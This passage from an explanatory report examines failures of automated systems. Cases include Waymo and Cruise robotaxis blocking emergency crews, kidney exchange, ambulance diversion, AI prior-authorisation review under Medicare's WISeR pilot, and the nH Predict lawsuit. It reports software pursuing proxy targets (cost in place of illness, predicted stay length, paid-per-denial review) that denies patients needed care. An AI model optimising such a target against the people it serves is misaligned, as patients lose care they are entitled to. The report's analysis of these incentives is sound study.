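The fix may still have made a difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. The cars could have passed stopped buses less often per week after the fix and still built up a larger total. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). A proper comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA demanded from Waymo in its December 2025 letter.

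### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for responses.

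The city described the results to the state regulator in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

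To see how such a backlog grows, suppose ten remote workers can each answer two questions a minute, and 100 cars each drive for ten minutes between questions. The cars send just under ten questions a minute, about half of what the workers can handle, so a car seldom waits much longer than the 30 seconds an answer takes. Now suppose that in a blackout, each car sends a question after every two minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 20 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every five minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for three, so about 60 of the 100 cars are blocking a road at any moment.

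A lone car in the same blackout would have waited 30 seconds, so this harm came from interaction. Each car's question to the remote operators lengthened the wait for the others, even if the cars never met or communicated, much as each agent's requests did in Anthropic's flooded queue. Asking was a cautious choice for the car and its passenger, but the blocked lane was an externality for everyone behind. Waymo had 70 remote operators for its national fleet, or one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

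Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems right, since the cars stopped and sent requests as designed, but the company had too few people ready to answer them. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

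Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. The company later apologised, gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and changed how it staffs major incidents. A state law also required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed that remote assistance needs regulation.

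Waymo ran the cars, the software and the support staff, so nobody had to work out which of many firms was responsible, but the city had trouble getting information. Waymo disclosed the number of cars and stoppages, and that 96% of the stoppages ended without anyone retrieving the car. It claimed confidentiality for the detailed records it gave the state, so the city couldn't see where each car had stopped or for how long. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo again declined at a public hearing in March to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

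The city's evidence has limits too. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its records aren't enough to fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. The city was also asking for stricter rules, so it had a reason to stress the harm. But its staff were busy with the emergency and reported only some of what they saw.

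### Groups of stopped Cruise cars

Two years earlier, San Francisco had similar trouble with Cruise. By August 2023, city officials had documented dozens of cases in which robotaxis stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic. In slides for a meeting that month, the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), asked both companies how often their cars had stopped, why, and how many of the stops had impeded emergency crews. On 10 August, the commission allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours.

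The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic for roughly 15 minutes. Cruise said that a music festival on the other side of the city had overloaded the mobile phone network, which its staff needed to guide the cars remotely. If so, the cars stopped because they all depended on one network, not because they interfered with one another. Their number still made the blockage worse, since drivers can usually get round one stopped car but not ten.

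The most serious accusation from that month remains disputed. The fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a bus and later died. Cruise replied that one of its cars had left before the ambulance did, and that the ambulance had room to pass the other. Three days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, and the car's passenger was injured. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

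### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The human driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and adding to her severe injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after others. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and failed to recognise that the woman was underneath the car. The fault lay in how one car perceived the collision and chose its response, and no other autonomous vehicle was involved. An engineering firm that Cruise hired concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

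As with the school buses, a rule meant to keep traffic moving led a car to move when it should have stayed still. In the blackout, cars made the opposite error and stayed still, so a higher penalty for blocking traffic would have reduced the harm there but made the other two problems worse. The cars needed to recognise which situation they were in.

Cruise met regulators the next day and showed them a video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings, and that Cruise's staff hadn't mentioned the dragging, hoping the video would make it clear. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators.

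California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. A complete log existed in this case, but it helped the regulators only after they had seen its contents.

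### Honking in a car park

In the summer of 2024, parked Waymo cars woke people in San Francisco by honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had begun using a car park beside blocks of flats, where its cars waited between trips. It had recently set the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, to prevent low-speed collisions. As they manoeuvred in and out of parking spaces, they kept triggering one another's horns.

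The cars followed the rule each time they honked, but the other car had no driver to hear it. A car alone in the car park would have stayed silent, so all of the harm came from the cars interacting. Testing one Waymo car among human drivers would have made the feature look like a success. Waymo said the feature had worked well on the streets and that it hadn't expected so many encounters in its own car parks. It changed the software that August.

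### Two rules for one ambulance

Cars can also block an ambulance if they give way in different directions. Hammond and colleagues tested this in simulated scenes where an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. They paired two 2023 language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. GPT-4 Vision described each scene in words, and each model chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. The pair blocked the ambulance in 77.5% of runs, compared with 5% for copies without that training.

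Hammond and colleagues say their experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, with its complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The two models couldn't confer before moving, and nobody would normally train cars for the same city on different countries' rules. A regulator could prevent this particular failure by requiring one convention. Waymo's cars shared a set of rules during the blackout, but one that had stopped in an ambulance's path still delayed it by 40 minutes.

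### How often robotaxis crash

Robotaxis' mistakes make the news partly because they are unfamiliar, so lists of incidents are weak evidence of whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The most detailed comparison is a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers used police records from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They adjusted for the kinds of road where Waymo operates and for injuries not reported to the police.

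Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes with at least one suspected serious injury were 85% less common, but these crashes are rare, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

Waymo has since reported similar results over longer distances. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. In March 2026, it told KQED that the figure for San Francisco alone was 88%.

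Insurance claims provide a check on safety that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving in 2024 and found two claims for bodily injury and nine for property damage. Human drivers would have been expected to generate 26 and 78, respectively. Waymo's newer cars and better safety equipment may explain some of the difference, but Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

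Waymo took part in all of this research, which is the obvious criticism of it. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes in reports that the federal government publishes, but they rely on the company for the mileage. Swiss Re had its own reasons to want accurate risk estimates, though it worked with Waymo's researchers. A human benchmark that averages in drunk and exhausted drivers is the right one for predicting what would happen if robotaxis replaced typical driving, but beating it doesn't show that robotaxis are safer than a sober, careful driver. Waymo's results also don't show that another company's robotaxis would be equally safe.

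Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average. Waymo had covered less than half that distance by September 2025. Serious crashes still happen. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into a collision that injured a child in Santa Monica.

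Even so, the reduction in injuries is large and consistent enough to be good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the areas where Waymo operates.

### Fewer crashes, but many failures at once

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still cause serious trouble, because the rate counts only crashes. It doesn't include a car that stops in front of an ambulance without hitting anything. Driving past a stopped school bus usually doesn't cause a crash either, and the added mileage very slightly improves the rate.

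A rate per mile also doesn't show when failures happen. According to KQED, Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve during the blackout. Few people would notice that many retrievals spread over a year, about one every six days. But these all happened during one emergency, on a day when the fire department received 58% more calls than usual. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, and may well crash more often there, but they don't depend on a shared group of 70 people to tell them whether to go.

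Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet wouldn't solve this. If the earlier example had 1,000 cars and 100 remote workers, 60% of the cars would still be stationary during a blackout, or 600 cars instead of 60. Claims Journal has published reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. Such tests could measure how many cars stop at once and how long they block a street, which crash statistics leave out.

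Running the same software in every car also lets a company correct mistakes faster. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in 12 days after finding the school-bus fault, and no city could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones, then began updating its cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

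But a software update had also introduced the school-bus fault. Waymo could limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a tenth of its cars first. Those cars would pass a tenth as many buses each week as the whole fleet would, though a rare fault would also take about ten times as long to show up.

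## Healthcare: hospitals and insurers with competing objectives

Waymo could correct the school-bus fault in every car because it owned the whole fleet, but no single organisation runs American healthcare. Hospitals look after their own patients, and insurers dispute the hospitals' bills. Each can act sensibly by its own standards and still leave someone without treatment. People make the decisions that cause the harm in kidney exchange and ambulance diversion, but software has a larger part in deciding which treatments an insurer will pay for.

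### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. NBER's research summary *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* describes two solutions. In a cycle, two or more patient-donor pairs trade, so that each donor gives to the patient in another pair. A chain begins when a donor with no particular patient in mind gives to the patient in one pair. That pair's donor then gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on.

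Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because nobody can force a donor to go ahead once their relative has a kidney. This keeps cycles short. Chains can run longer because if a donor backs out, the next pair misses out on that kidney but can still trade.

A hospital can arrange a kidney exchange among its own patient-donor pairs or submit them to a national platform, which searches across many hospitals. Suppose a northern hospital has pairs 1 and 2, which can swap kidneys. Pairs 3 and 4 are at other hospitals. Donor 1 could also give to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to patient 1, but no other matches are possible. The northern hospital can do its own swap, which produces two transplants. If it submits both pairs, the platform will choose the cycle through pairs 1, 3 and 4, which produces three.

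The northern hospital then gets one transplant instead of two, so it has a good reason to keep its pairs. If it does, patient 2 gains a kidney, but patients 3 and 4 go without. The hospital has done nothing wrong by its own patients. The internal swap would be the best possible outcome if there were no other hospitals, so the lost transplant results from the interaction between hospitals.

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) estimates that fixing such failures could increase exchange transplants in the United States by 30% to 63%. NBER puts the number of exchange patients at about 800 a year, so the increase would be roughly 240 to 500 transplants a year. The estimate depends on a model of how many transplants a pool of a given size can produce, which is one reason for the wide range. The finding that hospitals arranged most exchanges themselves, outside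 the national platforms, comes from the data rather than the model.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two causes. Hospitals count only part of the benefit their patients get from an exchange, so they give too much weight to the cost and trouble of using a platform. The platforms also reward hospitals poorly for submitting the pairs that help others most. For example, a pair whose donor has blood group O is useful because O kidneys suit patients of every blood group.

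The proposed remedy is a points system in which a hospital earns points for the extra transplants its submissions make possible and spends them when its patients receive kidneys. In the example, the platform can make three transplants with pair 1 and none without it, so pair 1 earns three points. The hospital spends one on patient 1 and has two left for later patients, which more than makes up for the transplant it gave up. Pair 2 earns no points. This is the difference reward from the earlier discussion of objectives, and it has the same purpose as the truthful mechanisms described there.

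Pairs 3 and 4 would each earn 1 point, because the platform could still make two transplants if either one were missing. The points would then total 5, but the platform would have only three kidneys to give. In a large pool the problem mostly goes away. If doubling the pool roughly doubles the number of transplants, the points for all the pairs add up to about the number of kidneys available. Points also don't pay for tests or platform fees. In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, a column for general readers, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2018) therefore also call for changes in how insurers reimburse hospitals.

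The National Kidney Registry, the largest American platform, now credits hospitals for submitting pairs and donors that help others to match. Exchange has grown to provide kidneys to more than 1,000 Americans a year, but that growth does not show whether hospitals have stopped withholding their easiest-to-match pairs. Britain avoids this question by running one national scheme for all its transplant centres.

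Autonomous systems contribute little to the loss. Platforms use software to find the best set of matches, but hospital staff decide which pairs to submit.

### Ambulance diversion

An overcrowded American emergency department can ask the ambulance service to take new patients elsewhere. The service may agree as long as at least one neighbouring department is still accepting ambulances. This practice, called diversion, lets hospitals share their spare capacity when it is used well. Suppose two small departments each have one team that is busy 80% of the time, with patients arriving at random and treatment taking 15 minutes on average. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 60 minutes if the departments work separately and about 27 minutes if every patient goes to whichever team is free first.

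Deo and Gurvich (2011), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion*, explain why hospitals may get little of this benefit. In their model, two departments each try to minimise their own patients' waiting time. A department that stays open while its neighbour diverts receives the neighbour's ambulances as well as its own, so each goes on diversion early to protect itself. When both are on diversion, each treats only its own patients.

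Delays in this defensive equilibrium are much longer than they would be if one planner coordinated the diversions. But the planner's best solution requires exact knowledge of arrival rates and lengths of stay, and it could leave one hospital worse off than before. A hospital that expects to lose from coordination will resist it. Deo and Gurvich therefore propose a simpler coordinated policy that comes close to the optimum without that knowledge and leaves both hospitals better off than in the defensive equilibrium.

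Cities were trying coordination before the model appeared. In 2006, Baltimore's fire department stationed an officer at a state centre to monitor hospitals and ambulances. According to American City & County's *Cities attempt to end ambulance diversion* (2006), the department hoped the officer could send most stable patients to hospitals with room for them.

The best evidence on how ambulance diversion affects patients comes from a 2011 study by Yu-Chu Shen and Renee Hsia of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients who had heart attacks in four California counties. When the nearest emergency department had been on diversion for at least 12 hours that day, 19% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 15% when it hadn't diverted at all. Shorter diversions had no clear effect. Hospitals divert longest on their most crowded days, so some of those deaths may be due to crowding that better coordination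 would not have relieved.

In 2009, Massachusetts banned most ambulance diversion, the practice of turning ambulances away from crowded emergency departments. Researchers who followed nine Boston-area emergency departments found that patients admitted to hospital spent about 10 minutes less in the emergency department after the ban, even though visits had increased. Diversion therefore hadn't been keeping waits down. A policy brief in the journal *Health Affairs*, reported by MedCity News, concluded that limits on diversion work better alongside other measures against overcrowding. Interaction between hospitals explains why they fail to share the beds they have, but not the shortage of beds, which would exist even if each hospital operated alone.

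Hospital staff request ambulance diversions, and the ambulance service grants them. An automated system that diverted ambulances whenever its own department's waiting time was at risk would respond to the same incentive as staff, and could do so faster.

### Software on both sides of a bill

Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval first. An insurer generally saves money when a patient goes without an expensive treatment, while a hospital that charges by the treatment earns more by providing it. Insurers now use AI to review requests and look for billing codes they consider unjustified. Hospitals use it to prepare requests, write appeals and search doctors' notes for diagnoses that justify a higher payment.

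A hospital and an insurer could both end up paying for software that gains them nothing. Suppose they dispute $10 million of treatment a year and on average split it evenly. Software that helps one side win costs $1 million. If only the hospital buys it, the hospital gets $7 million of the disputed money and has $6 million after paying for the software, instead of $5 million. The insurer keeps $3 million. If the insurer then buys the software too, the split is even again and the insurer has $4 million after paying for it. Both sides end up with $4 million, and they have spent the other $2 million on software.

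This result depends on the software doing nothing except win disputes. If it also saved each side $1.5 million in staff time, both would come out ahead. There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth, because most published figures don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that insurers and hospitals do.

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. In 2025 the health research organisation KFF reported that these insurers had denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so most of the roughly 2.8 million denials that were not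 appealed may have been correct. But if a tenth of them were wrong, insurers wrongly refused about 280,000 requests.

More recent figures come from hospitals, which have an interest in the dispute. CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital group, told Modern Healthcare that denials rose 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* adds that CommonSpirit's initial denials totaled $3 billion in billed charges. Insurers usually pay far less than the billed charge, so the amount at stake is smaller.

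*Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence in prior authorization review* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) notes an increase in reports of blanket denials made with the help of AI. Such reports can increase because people are paying more attention, and several of them concern the same few companies, including the one being sued over its nH Predict software.

Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare payments after its doctors began using AI to write their notes. The notes may simply have become more complete. Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans also gain from recording more diagnoses, because the government pays them more for sicker members. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that the plans' more intensive recording of diagnoses would cost the programme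 about $40 billion in 2025. The same insurer may therefore want more diagnoses listed when it bills the government but fewer when a hospital bills it. Most of these billing practices are older than the current AI systems.

**Administration.** Premier, a company that works for hospitals, estimated in 2025 that hospitals and other providers had spent $25.7 billion in a year on disputed claims, about $18 billion of it on claims that insurers eventually paid. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, doctors reported that prior authorisation took them and their staff 13 hours a week per doctor. If AI can write requests and appeals with almost no effort from staff, the spending and the hours could fall. But doctors could also send many more requests and appeals, as the agents in Anthropic's flooded queue did.

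### How the WISeR companies earn their money

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and some knee operations. Doctors can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

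CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the payment. For each request that a company turns down and that doesn't lead to a paid claim, the company receives

s × (1 − b) × C,

where C is the average amount Medicare recently paid for such claims in that region, b is the share that existing contractors used to reject anyway, and s is the company's percentage of the savings. If C is $5,000, b is 3% and s is, say, 10%, the company gets $485. An approval earns nothing.

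CMS added several protections. A human clinician must review every denial. A company gets paid only once for repeated refusals of the same treatment within 120 days, and it has to return the money if the doctor provides the treatment anyway, bills Medicare and wins an appeal. CMS also lowers the company's pay if audits and surveys show poor quality, and can demand corrections or end the contract.

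The appeal rule is weaker than it looks. DLA Piper (2026) explains that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. A doctor can resubmit a request before treating the patient, but one who gives up without treating the patient cannot appeal, and the company keeps its $485.

The quality adjustment is also small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company correctly denies 1,000 requests and earns $485,000. If it also wrongly denies 200, and doctors get 40 of those reversed, it is paid for 1,160 denials, or $562,600. A 10% cut leaves about $506,000, still more than it earned from correct denials alone. The payment formula therefore doesn't deter a company from doing this, though the threat of losing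 the contract may.

The fault here lies in the objective. CMS wants to reduce waste, but it pays reviewing companies for requests that go unpaid, a measure that also counts necessary treatment patients never received. A single company reviewing requests in one state would have the same incentive, even without a rival or hospital software. CMS had a precedent to learn from, as earlier Medicare audits paid by contingency fee led to denials and a large backlog of appeals, according to DLA Piper.

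### WISeR's first months

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and their colleagues compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients there received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The drop was largest in the first three months and then shrank.

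Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

If something else had changed in the pilot states, such as the economy, treatments outside the programme (last row) should have fallen there too. They fell by about 7% relative to other states, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than for the targeted treatments. WISeR therefore very probably caused most of the decline in targeted treatments. The records also included patients with other insurance, so the effect on people in traditional Medicare may have been larger.

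Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The treatments can carry risks, so some patients may be better off without them. Others were left in pain. In the records EFF obtained, doctors in Ohio described patients crying while they waited for a decision on spinal procedures.

Many of the delays had little to do with software making harsh decisions. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within three months. In New Jersey, 459 requests were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to respond within three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. Both companies blamed start-up problems and said they had since largely fixed them. In Washington state, 16 hospitals reported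 that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't finished, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. CMS went ahead anyway, and those requests were approved without the software evaluating them.

Elsewhere, two companies turned down over 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician looked again, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown University's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The second look therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Medicare Advantage plans often approve over 90% of requests, but they review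 a much wider range of treatments, and CMS chose the treatments on the WISeR list because it suspected waste.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many of these denials began with an AI recommendation. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes CMS's position that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. EFF replies that people tend to follow what software recommends, and that the public knows very little about the systems. A clinician who spends a minute on each case may be making the decision in name only, but the records released so far don't establish how carefully clinicians reviewed the cases.

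Congress could still end the WISeR pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but the temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on 11 December 2026.

### Does automation speed approval and cut waste?

Insurers argue that checking requests protects patients and keeps premiums down, and that software can approve the easy ones in moments. The first claim has decent support. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 to $5.8 billion on low-value treatment in 2022, and a study in which Medicare Advantage members received 9.2% less of such care. When CMS required approval for certain outpatient procedures, July-to-December spending on five of them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. An earlier programme for routine ambulance journeys reduced spending without any measured rise in emergency visits, hospital stays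 or deaths.

Those programmes are evidence for prior authorisation, but they don't depend on AI or on paying reviewers a share of the savings. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no bonus for a denial. If they can cut waste on those terms, WISeR's payment design is justified only if it makes reviews faster or more accurate.

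As evidence that AI can speed up reviews, CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer whose automated tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures, and an estimate that AI could take over 50% to 75% of the manual work. WISeR missed its own three-day target for many requests, but its launch was rushed, so this is a poor test of what the technology can do, and later figures may be better. Speed also matters less for patients if the software approves simple requests at once while disputed ones, where delay does the most harm, still wait for a person.

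The possible savings are limited as well. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use the targeted treatments and most of the spending on them is for skin substitutes for wounds. Rising prices drive much of that spending, and prior authorisation doesn't lower prices.

CMS could keep the reviews and change the incentive, most simply by paying the companies a flat fee for each accurate and timely decision, whether they approve or deny. If CMS prefers to pay a share of savings, it could fine companies for wrong denials found in its audits. With $485 at stake and a 5% chance that an audit catches any particular case, the fine would have to be at least $9,700 to make a wrong denial unprofitable, and higher if it should also reflect what the patient went through.

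## Healthcare: targets that stand in for patients' needs

The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot earn money when a claim goes unpaid, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Hospitals and insurers have had similar trouble with software designed around a single target they chose. The best-documented cases concern extra help for the chronically ill, stays in nursing facilities and alerts for sepsis. Each case involved one predictive model in an organisation run by people, so these cases are poor evidence of how AI agents interact. Teams of AI agents reached medicine later, and most of what researchers know about them comes from simulations.

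### Spending in place of illness

Many American health systems give their sickest patients extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked one such algorithm against the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the extra help.

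The algorithm didn't use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's cost in the following year. Black patients have less access to care, and at this hospital they cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked a Black patient below an equally ill White one.

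To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the algorithm to predict a different target would have achieved less. In new models trained on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

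The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received help.

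Most hospitals don't know whether their models have a similar flaw. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* survey by Nong and colleagues, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had checked for bias.

Some audits have been reassuring. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model at four health systems for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but the study found no other major differences. However, it counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics for them. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss count as not having it, and the audit can't detect the problem. An audit can therefore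 have the same kind of gap in its data as the spending algorithm.

A single clinic using the spending algorithm would have made the same mistake, so interaction between agents didn't cause the harm. The forecast was reasonable for planning an insurer's budget for the next year, but it became harmful when hospitals used it to decide who was ill enough to need help.

### Predicted stays and the nH Predict lawsuit

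A prediction can be right on average and still be a bad limit on care. Suppose three patients with similar fractures need 12, 16 and 32 days of rehabilitation, an average of 20. If an insurer stops paying after 20 days, the first two patients are unaffected because they have already gone home, but the third loses 12 days of care.

Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of using predictions in this way. The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation stays for the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans and has belonged to the group since 2020. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, that the software compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

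The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that the company let nH Predict replace doctors' judgement. *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, quotes the claim that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate" but expects only about 0.2% of policyholders to appeal.

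That 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. As with Medicare Advantage appeals in general, the figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, but a 90% reversal rate is a good reason to examine them.

Potter also cites internal documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff had less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day stay. If it applied to a staff member's average, a longer stay for one patient would have created pressure to shorten another's.

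UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates a patient's recovery, length of stay and needs after discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use it to help decide when to review a patient's case. They can approve care but not deny it. If they can't approve more care, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who UnitedHealth says decide without relying on nH Predict.

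Even on this account, the prediction can influence the outcome. A patient reviewed on day 15 can lose coverage that day, while one reviewed on day 25 probably keeps it until then. The evidence in the lawsuit would have to show whether the physicians' decisions were independent in practice.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. These figures cover requests made before care began, but the lawsuit is mostly about stays that the insurer cut short. The report also didn't determine whether software or people caused the rise.

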